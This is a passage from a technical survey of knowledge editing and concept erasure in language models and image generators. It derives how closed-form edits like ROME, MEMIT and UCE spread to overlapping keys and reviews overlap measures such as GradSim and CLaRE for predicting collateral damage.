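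After unlearning in English with GradDiff, the unwanted answers kept almost none of their probability in English, but 25% in French, 63% in Japanese and 88% in Hindi. With NPO, a gentler method that treats these answers as examples to avoid, they kept 26% in English, 71% in French and 98% in Hindi. Unlearning in Hindi with GradDiff had a similarly limited effect on English, where the answers kept 80% of their probability.

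Similarity in grammar was the best predictor of how far unlearning spread between languages, but there were exceptions. After unlearning with GradDiff in English, the answers kept only 32% of their probability in Korean, even though its grammar is very different from that of English.

Collateral damage was also mostly confined to English. After GradDiff, answers about authors the model was supposed to remember kept 75% of their probability in English, 90% in French and 95% in Hindi. A developer who tested only in English would therefore overestimate both how thoroughly the model had forgotten the target and how much harm the edit had done in other languages.

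Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also tested national stereotypes, but not hazardous biology. The model learned about the invented authors through fine-tuning, whereas it would normally learn biology during its original training, from far more text. Knowledge learned that way may be more widely shared between languages, and if so, unlearning it in English would affect other languages more.

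## Why changing one association moves others

Edits damage concepts close to their target in both image generators and language models. For methods that rewrite a linear layer in one calculation, a short derivation gives the exact change in that layer's output for every other key. The formula is nearly the same for ROME and MEMIT, which edit language models, as for TIME and UCE, which edit image generators.

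### One formula for both kinds of model

A linear layer with matrix $W$ retrieves the value $Wk$ for the key $k$. Suppose a developer wants the key for "horse", $k_*$, to retrieve a new value $v_*$, such as the value for "animal". The change the developer wants is $r = v_* - Wk_*$. Other keys should keep their values, and these form the columns of a matrix $K$. The edit adds to $W$ the matrix $\Delta$ that minimises

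$$\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta k_* - r\rVert^2$$

The first term measures unwanted changes at the preserved keys, and the second measures how far the edit falls short at the target. MEMIT, TIME and UCE use this "soft" version, which may edit the target only partly. ROME instead requires $\Delta k_* = r$ exactly and minimises only the first term. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective in these two ways, although most researchers had treated them as different algorithms.

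Let $C = KK^\top$, which records how heavily the preserved keys use each direction. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, in both versions, the solution has the form

$$\Delta = s\,k_*^\top C^{-1}$$

for some vector $s$. Applying $\Delta$ to the target gives $\Delta k_* = q\,s$, where $q$ is the number $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$. The exact version needs this to equal $r$, so $s = r/q$. In the soft version, the derivative gives $s = r - \Delta k_*$, so $s = r/(1+q)$. The change at any other key $k$ is therefore

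$$\Delta k = r\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\ \text{(exact)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \Delta k = r\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{1+k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\ \text{(soft)}$$

The edit moves every other value along the same line as the target's value. How far a value moves depends on how much its key overlaps with the target's key, after $C^{-1}$ has down-weighted the directions that preserved keys use heavily. If the keys don't overlap in this sense, the value doesn't change. The logical relation between the concepts has no effect, so if the keys for "foal" and "donkey" overlap equally with the key for "horse", their values would move equally far, although erasing "horse" should remove only the foal.

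The methods differ mainly in what they put into $C$:

| Method | Layer it edits | Constraint | Contents of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One feed-forward block | Exact | Keys sampled from Wikipedia text |
| ReFACT | One feed-forward block in an image generator's text encoder | Exact | Keys sampled from Wikipedia text |
| MEMIT | Several feed-forward blocks | Soft | Average over sampled keys, times a weight $\lambda$ (typically 15,000) |
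| TIME | Cross-attention | Soft | The identity matrix $I$, times a weight $\lambda$ |
| UCE | Cross-attention | Soft | Concepts that the developer lists, plus the axes of the embedding space |

Arad and colleagues reused ROME's update formula unchanged in ReFACT and developed a new procedure only for choosing $v_*$. *Empty SPACE*, from May 2026, still uses UCE's objective but solves it iteratively, leaving many of the matrix's entries at zero.

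The formula predicts selective damage to related concepts only if related concepts have overlapping keys, which depends on what the network has learned.

### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, the keys are horse (1, 0), donkey (0.8, 0.6) and castle (0, 1). The inner product of two keys is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 0.8 for horse and donkey, and 0 for horse and castle.

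If $C = I$, the edit protects all directions equally and the exact formula reduces to these inner products. Donkey moves 80% as far as horse, and castle doesn't move.

Suppose the developer now protects donkey by adding its key $d$ to the preserved set with a weight of 9, so that $C = I + 9dd^\top$. The inverse is $I - 0.9dd^\top$, and multiplying it by the horse key gives (0.424, −0.432). The inner products of this vector with the horse, donkey and castle keys are 0.424, 0.08 and −0.432. Dividing all three by 0.424 gives the exact edit's effect on each key, and dividing them by 1.424 gives the soft edit's effect.

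| Edit | Horse | Donkey | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, $C = I$ | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Exact, donkey protected | 100% | 19% | −102% |
| Soft, $C = I$ | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| Soft, donkey protected | 30% | 6% | −30% |

Protecting donkey has moved the damage to castle, which doesn't overlap with horse but changes because it overlaps with donkey. The minus sign means that castle's value moves in the opposite direction to horse's. To leave donkey completely unchanged, the edit would have to act along a direction perpendicular to donkey's key. A plane has only one such direction, and using it would move castle by −133%.

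Separating two similar keys also requires a larger change to the weights. With donkey fully protected, the exact edit would be 1.67 times as large as with $C = I$. This factor is one over the sine of the angle between the two keys, so it grows without limit as the keys become more alike.

The soft constraint reduces every entry in a row by the same factor. When the developer protects donkey, it still moves 19% as far as horse, but horse moves only 30% of the way to its new value. This is a simple version of the conflict in EraseBench, where protecting tigers and panthers made cats reappear.

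The same reasoning explains a limit of TIME. Editing a single key $k_*$ changes the output for another key $k$ by $r\,k_*^\top k/(\lambda + k_*^\top k_*)$, so raising $\lambda$ weakens the edit everywhere without making it more selective. In Orgad and colleagues' beach example, an edit with this formula can put cows on the beach without also putting goats there only if the cows' keys overlap with $k_*$ more than the goats' keys do. A medium-strength edit could then change the picture for cows but not for goats.

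UCE can change the proportions because the developer chooses what goes into $C$. Gandikota and colleagues tested this by trying to make Stable Diffusion draw equal numbers of men and women in 35 professions. Changing the gender ratio for doctors can also change it for teachers. On a scale where 0 means equal numbers, the average imbalance was 0.67 before editing and 0.44 after TIME. Adding UCE's preservation term to TIME lowered it to 0.31. The full UCE procedure, which also adjusts each profession's edit in stages, lowered it to 0.22.

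In practice, the choice between exact and soft constraints often matters little. Gupta and colleagues compared ROME and MEMIT when each edited only one layer. In GPT-J, the original answer remained more probable than the new one for 81.9% of neighbouring facts after ROME and 82.1% after MEMIT. The trade-off in the example appeared on a small scale in Llama-2-7B, where MEMIT's edits carried over to fewer paraphrases than ROME's (91.7% compared with 96.7%) but preserved slightly more neighbouring facts (82.8% compared with 80.8%).

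### Why more dimensions help, and crowding hurts

Castle moved in the example because, with only two dimensions, the edit could not protect donkey without also moving castle. Suppose the layer has three dimensions, with horse at (1, 0, 0), donkey at (0.8, 0, 0.6) and castle at (0, 1, 0). Horse and donkey overlap as much as before, but donkey and castle no longer overlap. Protecting donkey with the same weight still reduces its movement to 19%, but castle no longer moves because the edit compensates along the third axis, where horse and castle are both zero.

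This works only while no other concept uses the third axis. If the network also represents bridges at (0, 0, 1), an edit that protects donkey moves bridges by −102%. An exact edit can leave a set of keys unaffected only if the target's key is not a linear combination of them.

Real layers have many more dimensions but also many more keys. According to Gupta and colleagues, the keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, and editing methods preserve far more than 6,400 keys. The calculation requires 6,400 of these to be linearly independent, because otherwise $C$ has no inverse. The preserved keys therefore span the whole space, so no direction is orthogonal to all of them, and every edit must change the layer's output for at least some of them.

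The average disturbance can still be small. The exact formula implies that the root-mean-square ripple, for a typical target and other keys drawn from the same text, is about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. For 6,400 dimensions, that is 1/80, or about 1.3% of the change at the target. Serious damage from a single edit must therefore come from the few keys that overlap with the target much more than average.

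Small disturbances add up over many edits. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase the styles of some of 1,000 artists while preserving the rest. In the table, the CLIP score measures how well images of ordinary scenes match their prompts (higher is better), and FID measures image quality (lower is better).

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 15.6 |
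| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

The researchers suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images well. Another possible explanation is crowding, since Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings have only 768 dimensions and 500 edits constrain many of them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the number of preserved artists also fell as the number of erased artists rose. Preservation clearly mattered, because when the researchers erased ten artists and preserved at least 500, there was almost no interference even with artists in neither group.

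The number of edits a layer can hold depends on more than its number of dimensions. Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT could write 1,024 facts at once into a single layer of GPT-2 XL and 4,096 into one of GPT-J, but only 256 into one of Llama-2-7B, even though Llama-2-7B's keys have more dimensions than GPT-2 XL's.

### Fine-tuning follows the same rule for small steps

ESD, RMU and other fine-tuning methods don't solve for a new matrix. They take many small steps, each of which moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient $g_*$ of the edit's error. If $f$ is some other output of the network, such as the probability of an unrelated answer, a step of size $\eta$ changes it by approximately

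$$f(\theta - \eta g_*) - f(\theta) \approx -\eta\,(\nabla f)^\top g_*$$

Editing one output changes another approximately in proportion to the inner product of their gradients with respect to the model's weights. The edit barely changes the other output if the two depend on different weights or if their effects through shared weights cancel out. GradSim, which measures how similar two facts' gradients are, builds on this reasoning.

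For one linear layer, the inner product of the gradients splits into two factors:

$$(e_*^\top e)\,(k_*^\top k)$$

The first factor depends on $e_*$ and $e$, the directions in which the layer's output would have to move to change the edit's error and the other output, respectively. The second factor is the overlap between the two keys. Two inputs with similar keys can still interfere little if the rest of the network uses different parts of the layer's output for each. In a full network, the contributions of all the edited layers add up.

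Fine-tuning a single linear layer by plain gradient descent gives the same result as the first row of the example. Each step changes the matrix only along $k_*$, so training until horse retrieves its new value produces the exact edit with $C = I$, and donkey moves 80% as far as horse. Fine-tuning protects donkey only if the training data includes it, so a retain set serves the same purpose as $C$ in a closed-form edit.

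Meng and colleagues compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. They expected linear edits to spread most to subjects with similar internal representations, so they tested each edit on other subjects that shared the original answer. For example, after editing the Eiffel Tower's location, they tested the model on the Louvre's. The table shows how often the model still preferred the original answer for these other subjects.

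| Model | Before editing | After ROME | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | 83.0% | 78.9% | 10.3% |

On a separate benchmark, fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on control questions drawn from random facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The two benchmarks use different edits and scores, but the contrast is consistent with the algebra, since ROME uses $C$ to give less weight to directions that many keys share and fine-tuning without a retain set does not.

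A developer can also remove the part of each step that would move similar concepts. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, collect concepts similar to the target and subtract the gradient's component in the space spanned by those concepts' embeddings. They prove that the remaining step has no first-order effect on those concepts. In the two-dimensional example, removing donkey's direction changes the horse step from (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48). Donkey then stays still, horse moves only 36% as far per step, and castle moves 133% as far as horse in the opposite direction, as it did with full protection.

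*CaseEdit* (2025) applies null-space editing to small language models, confining each edit to directions that preserved keys don't use. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman and colleagues, 2026) leaves an image generator's weights unchanged. It removes the target from the cross-attention values during generation, along a direction that gives less weight to components that retained concepts depend on.

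### How much stored facts overlap

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not quite, perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured it for facts in August 2024, using the fraction in the exact formula:

$$p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}$$

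This is the share of an edit's change at fact $i$ that would also reach fact $j$. The numerator is the same in both directions, but the denominator isn't, so editing $i$ can disturb $j$ more than editing $j$ disturbs $i$. In GPT-2 Small, for example, $p$ is 0.94 from Mac OS X 10.1 to Windows 8.1 and 0.82 in the other direction. Such differences may contribute to the asymmetric damage that Bui and colleagues found in Stable Diffusion.

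Hu and colleagues tested 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B, on 128 facts that all the models completed correctly, and calculated $p$ for every pair of facts. Every layer of every model had some overlap between different facts. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large, so an edit would hardly affect most facts but strongly affect a small number.

Overlap was weaker in larger models. In the first layer, the twentieth-highest value of $p$ was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. The researchers also compared models of different sizes within three families using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values cluster tightly and a few lie far away. Kurtosis generally rose with size, which they interpret as a sign of weaker superposition. Geometry alone would explain some of the decline in overlap, because larger models' keys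 have more dimensions. Kurtosis is also an indirect measure of superposition, since a few extreme overlaps can raise it.

The overlaps were visible only in keys adjusted with $C$. In Llama-3-8B, most pairs of adjusted keys were close to perpendicular, while the raw activations showed no such tendency. The cosine similarity of raw activations may therefore poorly predict what a ROME edit will disturb.

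Some pairs of facts overlapped strongly in every model that Hu and colleagues examined in detail. One pair was the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, both Russian. Hu and colleagues conclude that such facts are closely related, and predict that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in the first layer would also change Bukovsky's. The two men also have similar names, which may explain some of the overlap.

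Shared spelling explains these pairs better. The researchers read each key at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-J, each layer's attention and feed-forward block run in parallel, according to the equations Meng and colleagues give for MEMIT. The first feed-forward block therefore receives only the embedding of the current token, so any two names that end in the same token have identical keys there. Seven pairs had a $p$ of 1.00 in GPT-J, including Pierre Trabaud with Patrick Rambaud and Windows 8.1 with Mac OS X 10.1. The next-highest value was 0.13, for Windows 2000 with the Honda S2000.

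So the persistent pairs are poor evidence that language models store related facts together. ROME normally edits middle layers, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name. But shared endings can still matter in practice, and may explain why ReFACT's edits to "President of the United States" affected pictures of the "flag of the United States".

**When edits accumulate.** After $n$ successive edits, the disturbance at a stored fact is the sum of $n$ terms, each equal to a value of $p$ times the change made by that edit. The earliest edits are disturbed most, because every later edit can affect them. Hu and colleagues kept editing GPT-J with ROME until it lost unrelated facts, and they call superposition the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails. They expect the disturbance to grow in proportion to the number of edits. But the values of $p$ average about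 zero, so many of the terms should cancel and the total may grow more slowly.

Other work suggests that superposition is only part of the explanation. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that r-ROME, a repaired version of ROME, avoids the sudden collapse that repeated edits caused in the original. The edited model's performance on other tasks still declines slowly as edits accumulate, as many small disturbances would cause it to do.

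Making the edits together also helps limit damage to unrelated knowledge. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J. Accuracy on unrelated questions was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT wrote all the facts at once and 0.9% after ROME wrote them one by one. MEMIT also spread its changes over several layers, so making the edits together may not account for the whole difference.

Lee and colleagues found a similar contrast when they erased 12 styles or objects from Stable Diffusion. Erasing them one by one soon ruined other concepts, especially those of the same kind, while erasing them all at once preserved many more. They also found that keys and values changed more for concepts whose text embeddings were closer to the target's, as the algebra predicts for an edit without protection.

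### What the algebra leaves out

The formulas give the change in one layer's output, not in the final answer or picture. Later layers are nonlinear, so a 19% change in donkey's value doesn't mean that 19% of donkeys disappear. Lee and colleagues showed this by blending the weights of an original and an edited image generator in different proportions. For many concepts, the pictures looked the same over a wide range of blends, and then the target suddenly disappeared. A neighbour could likewise show no visible damage after several small disturbances and then disappear after one more.

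The formulas also treat the keys as fixed, which is accurate for UCE and TIME because the text encoder produces their keys and neither method edits it. In MEMIT, however, the keys can change, because an edit to one feed-forward block alters the input to every later one. MEMIT therefore edits layers in order, recalculating the keys and the remaining error after each. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* follows the same procedure. An edit to several layers can move a neighbour by changing the value that its key retrieves and by changing the key itself.

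For fine-tuning, the gradient rule is reliable only while the total change to the weights is small. Lee and colleagues bound the damage to retained concepts with two terms, one proportional to the size of the change and the other to its square. When a model performs well on the retained concepts, the gradient of its error on them is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes and the second can dominate. A neighbour that looks safe when error gradients are compared before the edit could therefore still be damaged by a large edit.

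Large changes are a particular problem when edits come one after another. Lee and colleagues found that erasing concepts one by one moved the weights much further from their original values than erasing them together. The difference was still considerable after six concepts, when both approaches had used 2,100 training steps, so extra training alone does not explain it.

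## How well overlap predicts where an edit spreads

If edits spread because facts and concepts share structure, a developer should be able to predict what an edit will disturb by measuring that overlap in the unedited model. Most of the proposed measures use the cosine similarity between two vectors, which may be gradients, activations or text embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

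### Comparing gradients

A small edit changes another output roughly in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a related score called GradSim. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

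where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P_\theta$ for the probability it gives an answer. For example, $x$ might be that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States, and $y$ that he speaks English. A high score means that the same changes to the weights would make both answers more likely.

GradSim ignores the lengths of the gradients. It also uses the old answers, while an edit pushes the model toward a new one. So it is better understood as a measure of whether the model stores two facts in the same place than as a calculation of what a particular edit will do.

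Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT edits from RippleEdits. If an edit makes DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, for example, the model's answer about what language he speaks should change to Arabic. The researchers sampled 50 short answers to each follow-up question, counted how many contained the right answer, and measured how much the edit raised that answer's log-probability. On the four criteria that require a change, the correlation between GradSim and these measures reached 0.85.

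That figure may overstate how finely GradSim can rank facts. The data points form two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if the score predicts little within either.

GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in log-probability on the two criteria that test what should stay the same. Qin and colleagues take this as confirmation that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge should change. But it also means GradSim did not predict unwanted changes in their tests. This may be partly because they recorded rises as positive and falls as negative. If the log-probabilities of facts with high GradSim scores changed a lot but in both directions, no overall trend would appear.

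### Errors that follow storage instead of logic

Qin and colleagues also examined cases, such as negation, where logic and storage predict different results. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, GPT-2 and Llama completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The probability of the new answer rose almost together in the original sentence and its negation. The gradients for the two sentences were very similar, so the models apparently store a statement and its opposite in much the same place.

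In another error, which the researchers call "over-ripple", the edited model gives the new answer to a different question. Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, it may answer "Syria". For such questions, the edited fact's gradient was much closer to the wrong answer's gradient than to the right answer's. The algebra of closed-form edits suggests the same error, because an edit moves every overlapping value along the same line as the target's. Here that line leads toward "Syria", but the correct answer, "Arabic", requires a different direction.

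Edits can also fail to spread where they should, as when the same fact is expressed in another language. Qin and colleagues edited facts in one language in Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, and tested them in the other. The edits mostly failed to carry over, and the GradSim scores for the same fact in the two languages were mostly near zero. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues found a similar pattern in unlearning, where facts removed in English kept most of their probability in Hindi.

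The abstract of Qin and colleagues' paper links all these failures to very low GradSim. That fits the translation failures but not the negation failures, where GradSim was very high. A simpler account that fits both is that an edit spreads where storage overlaps, even when logic requires the opposite.

This account assumes that gradients show where a model stores a fact, but there is little direct evidence for this. Qin and colleagues worded a fact about DiCaprio's currency in three ways and found that the gradients' sizes were distributed similarly across the 32 layers of Llama-7B. But two gradients can be equally large in every layer and still involve different weights within each one.

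### Comparing activations

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, proposed a cheaper measure that needs no gradients. Their score, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity of two activations:

$$\mathrm{CLaRE}(i,j)=\cos\big(h_i,\ h_j\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation for fact $i$ at the last token of its subject. Baser and colleagues read it at the deepest layer that causal tracing identifies as important for recalling facts, about a third of the way through the network. In Llama-3-8B, this vector takes up 16 kilobytes per fact, whereas a full gradient takes up 32 gigabytes. The smaller size allowed the researchers to compare all pairs among 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects, drawn from RippleEdits, MQuAKE and a third collection.

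To test the score, they used 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, editing one fact in each pair and using the other as a control. They did this with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two methods that limit how much an edit disturbs the weights, RECT and PRUNE. They measured the change in the control fact both as the total shift in the model's raw output scores for all possible next tokens and as the absolute change in the log-probability of the original answer. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five editing methods.

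| Model | Change measured in the control fact | CLaRE | GradSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | All output scores | 0.85–0.92 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-2 XL | Original answer | 0.75–0.82 | 0.53–0.56 |
| GPT-J | All output scores | 0.86–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| GPT-J | Original answer | 0.80–0.85 | 0.51–0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B | All output scores | 0.80–0.88 | 0.39–0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original answer | 0.70–0.80 | 0.31–0.47 |

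CLaRE did better than GradSim in every comparison. The results for the original answer are more informative than those for the size of the shift, because an edit that raised every output score equally would count as a large shift without changing any probabilities. Neither measure distinguishes collateral damage from changes that the edit entails.

Baser and colleagues found moderate correlations between GradSim and the original answer, whereas Qin and colleagues found none for facts that should stay the same. These results do not necessarily conflict. Baser and colleagues chose their pairs differently and ignored the direction of each change, so rises and falls could not cancel out.

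### How the choice of pairs may raise the correlations

Baser and colleagues first edited each model with AlphaEdit, then chose their 1,000 pairs to cover a broad range of shifts in the output scores instead of sampling at random. This ensured that the sample contained large ripples, but it also meant selecting pairs by the outcome that CLaRE was supposed to predict.

Such a selection can raise a correlation considerably. Suppose that the correlation would be 0.5 in a random sample, and that the selection doubles the standard deviation of the outcome. If the relation is linear with even scatter, the correlation becomes

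$$\frac{0.5\times 2}{\sqrt{1-0.5^2+0.5^2\times 2^2}}\approx 0.76$$

Baser and colleagues used rank correlations, so the formula is only a rough guide, but their other results suggest some inflation. Most pairs in their collection had a CLaRE score between 0.2 and 0.6, and edits caused little change in control facts with scores below about 0.7. For most pairs in a random sample, differences in the score would therefore be of little use in predicting the outcome.

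Because the researchers tested all five methods on the same pairs, the inflation could affect every method's results but should matter less for the comparison between CLaRE and GradSim. CLaRE's advantage over GradSim is therefore better supported than any single value in the table.

The paper also gives inconsistent values for CLaRE's correlation on Llama-3-8B. A comparison of layers reports 0.62 to 0.71 instead of 0.80 to 0.88, though it uses the same pairs and measures the same shift in output scores. Even the lower values are well above GradSim's, but the discrepancy leaves the strength of the relation uncertain.

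### What a high score means

In that comparison of layers, CLaRE's chosen layer came within one percentage point of the best layer for every model and method. Choosing the layer a third of the way through the network lost at most 1.4 points. A developer can therefore use CLaRE without causal tracing.

The five editing methods also make their changes in this region of the network, by writing new values into feed-forward layers. The algebra implies that such an edit should disturb facts whose keys overlap with the target's. CLaRE may work well partly because it reads the activations close to the edit. Its success is weaker evidence that it would work for fine-tuning methods such as RMU, which Baser and colleagues did not test.

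Still, CLaRE ranked the disturbances well using raw activations, at least in a sample with a wide range of outcomes. That is better than one might have expected from Hu and colleagues' work on superposition, in which overlaps between facts were visible only in adjusted keys.

A high score indicates a risk of disturbance, but some high-scoring pairs barely change. In GPT-2 XL, the capitals of Denmark and Sweden have a CLaRE score of 0.88, but changing Denmark's capital to London altered the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Some other effects that Baser and colleagues call "minimal" are larger than the word suggests. Changing the official language of the Italian Republic to French altered the log-probability of the Dutch Republic's language by 2.12, a factor of about eight in probability if the logarithm is natural. Low scores were more reliable, because editing one fact in a low-scoring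 pair rarely changed the other much.

In GPT-J, the fact with the most high scores is Kate Winslet's citizenship, which scores above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11% of the collection. Three of the next four facts concern where Audrey Hepburn was born, died and was buried. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 88% of the links connect facts about different subjects. A developer who protected only other facts about the same subject would leave most of the linked facts unprotected.

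But similar wording may account for some of the links. The 11,427 facts use only 212 prompt formats, and many prompts share long openings such as "The name of the country of citizenship of". Word order also matters, because a left-to-right model computes the activation at the end of the subject's name using only the text up to that point. In "Ernest Hemingway is a citizen of", that activation cannot reflect the words about citizenship, so CLaRE would give the same score for any other fact worded with his name first.

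### Entailed changes and damage need different forecasts

Huang and colleagues compared gradients and keys on the same edits, using GPT-J and five editing methods. For each edit, they calculated the average similarity between the edited fact and its neighbours, once with gradients and once with keys. They also measured how tightly the keys of the facts to be preserved clustered. They divided the edits into equal thirds by each measure and compared the results.

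With most methods, more of the entailed changes occurred when gradients were more similar, but gradient similarity was only weakly related to damage. Damage increased with key similarity but was most clearly related to how tightly the preserved facts clustered, perhaps because an edit that reaches one fact in a dense group is likely to reach the others.

This helps reconcile the earlier results. GradSim did well on entailed changes in Qin and colleagues' tests, while CLaRE, which compares activations as key similarity does, did better on changes to control facts. A developer should probably use activations or keys to choose which facts to protect, and gradients to estimate which consequences will follow from the edit.

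Entailed changes occurred most often when keys were moderately similar. Very similar keys could reduce them if neighbouring facts needed different new answers, as when DiCaprio's citizenship has to become "Syria" and his language "Arabic".

### Forecasts for image generators

Research on image generators has relied more on text embeddings. Lee and colleagues erased the style "Abstractionism" and measured how often a classifier still recognised other styles. The classifier recognised styles less often when their text embeddings were closer to that of "Abstractionism", a negative correlation that Lee and colleagues describe as strong.

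Lee and colleagues' result is easier to interpret because their starting model, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on 60 styles and 20 objects, drew all of them recognisably more than 98% of the time. In Bui and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the model got worse at drawing the fragile concepts "oboe" and "bell cote" after almost any erasure, which no measure of similarity to the target could have predicted. However, Lee and colleagues' plot covers only one erased style.

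Text embeddings are also the keys of the cross-attention layers that many erasure methods edit. High similarity between two concepts' embeddings can therefore mean that the concepts are related in meaning, that their keys overlap where the edit acts, or both. The algebra predicts more damage to similar embeddings even if meaning has no effect.

Tests on concepts whose embeddings and meanings disagree would be useful. *CRCE* (2025), a paper on another erasure method, points out that distances between embeddings in CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses, can differ from human judgements of similarity. It also shows that prompts for a single concept may be scattered instead of clustering around it. Text embeddings can also miss overlap that arises later in the network, as apparently happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments with FLUX. Their entanglement coefficient, κ, uses the image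 generator's activations instead.

Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, used a Llama model, separate from the image generator, to predict where an edit would spread. They asked it to list concepts close to a target, then had it rank a shuffled list three times and averaged the ranks. To measure damage to each of the top ten concepts, they generated 30 images with the original generator and 30 with the edited one. They compared the two sets using kernel inception distance (KID), which rises as the sets become less alike.

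When researchers erased "Formula 1 car", concepts that a language model ranked as closer to it tended to change more. This held for every erasure method and language model they used. Larger language models gave stronger correlations for this target and for "Van Gogh style". A language model's rankings can therefore help researchers choose which concepts to test, even without access to the generator's weights.

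The evidence is limited, though. With ten concepts, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and 30 images give a noisy estimate of KID. Each language model also wrote its own list of concepts. The smallest model suggested "Formula 2 car" and "Racing motorcycle", while the largest suggested specific vehicles such as "Chaparral 2J". The larger models may have done better because they ranked concepts more accurately or because they chose different ones.

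Some of the listed concepts should arguably change along with the edited one. "Grand Prix car" is nearly a synonym of "Formula 1 car", and "The Starry Night", which appears in all but one of the lists for "Van Gogh style", is a Van Gogh painting. KID counts changes that follow from the edit as damage. It also records any change in the pictures, even if the concept remains recognisable.

### How the two kinds of evidence compare

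| Measure | Where it comes from | What it predicts | Strength of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim, tested by Qin and colleagues | Gradients of a language model's weights | Entailed changes | Up to 0.85 |
| GradSim, tested by Qin and colleagues | Gradients of a language model's weights | Changes to facts that should stay the same | Not significant |
| GradSim, tested by Baser and colleagues | Gradients of a language model's weights | Size of any change to a control fact | 0.31–0.69 |
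| CLaRE | Activations at one layer of a language model | Size of any change to a control fact | 0.70–0.92 |
| Text-embedding similarity | An image generator's text encoder | Loss of other styles | Described as strong, for one erased style |
| Ranking by a language model | Outside the image generator | Change in pictures of related concepts | Varies with the language model, ten concepts per test |

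Studies of both kinds of model have found that concepts closer to the edited one tend to change more, but the results do not show in which kind edits spread more predictably, because they measure different things. The language-model studies measure changes in probability, which can be large without altering the answer. The image studies measure whether a style is still recognisable or how different the pictures look. A fair comparison would test a random sample of neighbouring concepts and use the same kind of measure for both, such as activations inside the edited network.

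### Meaning and overlap are different things

All these results are correlations, as Qin, Baser and Huang and their colleagues acknowledge for their own work. Concepts that share structure inside a network usually have related meanings. They may also appear together in the training data, have similar names or be equally hard for the model to recall. Any of these factors could be related to both the overlap and the damage.

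Concepts can also be related in meaning in several ways, and two concepts can be close by one measure but distant by another. *Erasing More Than Intended?* separates concepts that look alike from concepts that are often paired, such as the sun and moon. Saha and colleagues also count differing attributes.

A 2024 study of GPT-2 XL by Wang and colleagues helps to separate meaning from overlap. They made 100 MEMIT edits in sequence and mapped the effects by linking each edited entity to the entities its edit affected most. As the edits accumulated, the map became more like a network based on the similarity of the model's embeddings and less like the network of links in Wikidata. The match was incomplete, because the map's links were spread more evenly over the entities than those in either network.

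Negation and translation provide clearer evidence that edits spread according to gradient overlap rather than meaning. A sentence and its negation have similar gradients despite their opposite meanings, and an edit to one changes both. The same fact in English and Chinese has dissimilar gradients, and an edit made in one language mostly stays there.

Even these cases do not prove that overlap causes the spread. A sentence and its negation also share almost all their words, while the English and Chinese versions of a sentence share almost none, so wording alone could produce the same pattern. Testing whether overlap is the cause requires changing the overlap between two concepts while keeping their meaning and wording the same.

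## Whether a concept can be erased without harming its neighbours

If edits spread because concepts overlap inside a network, some damage may be unavoidable however good the method. Wang and colleagues argue this for image generators in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*. They derive a minimum disturbance that any thorough erasure must cause, and compare thirteen existing methods to see whether any can erase a concept thoroughly without disturbing its neighbours.

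### The definitions

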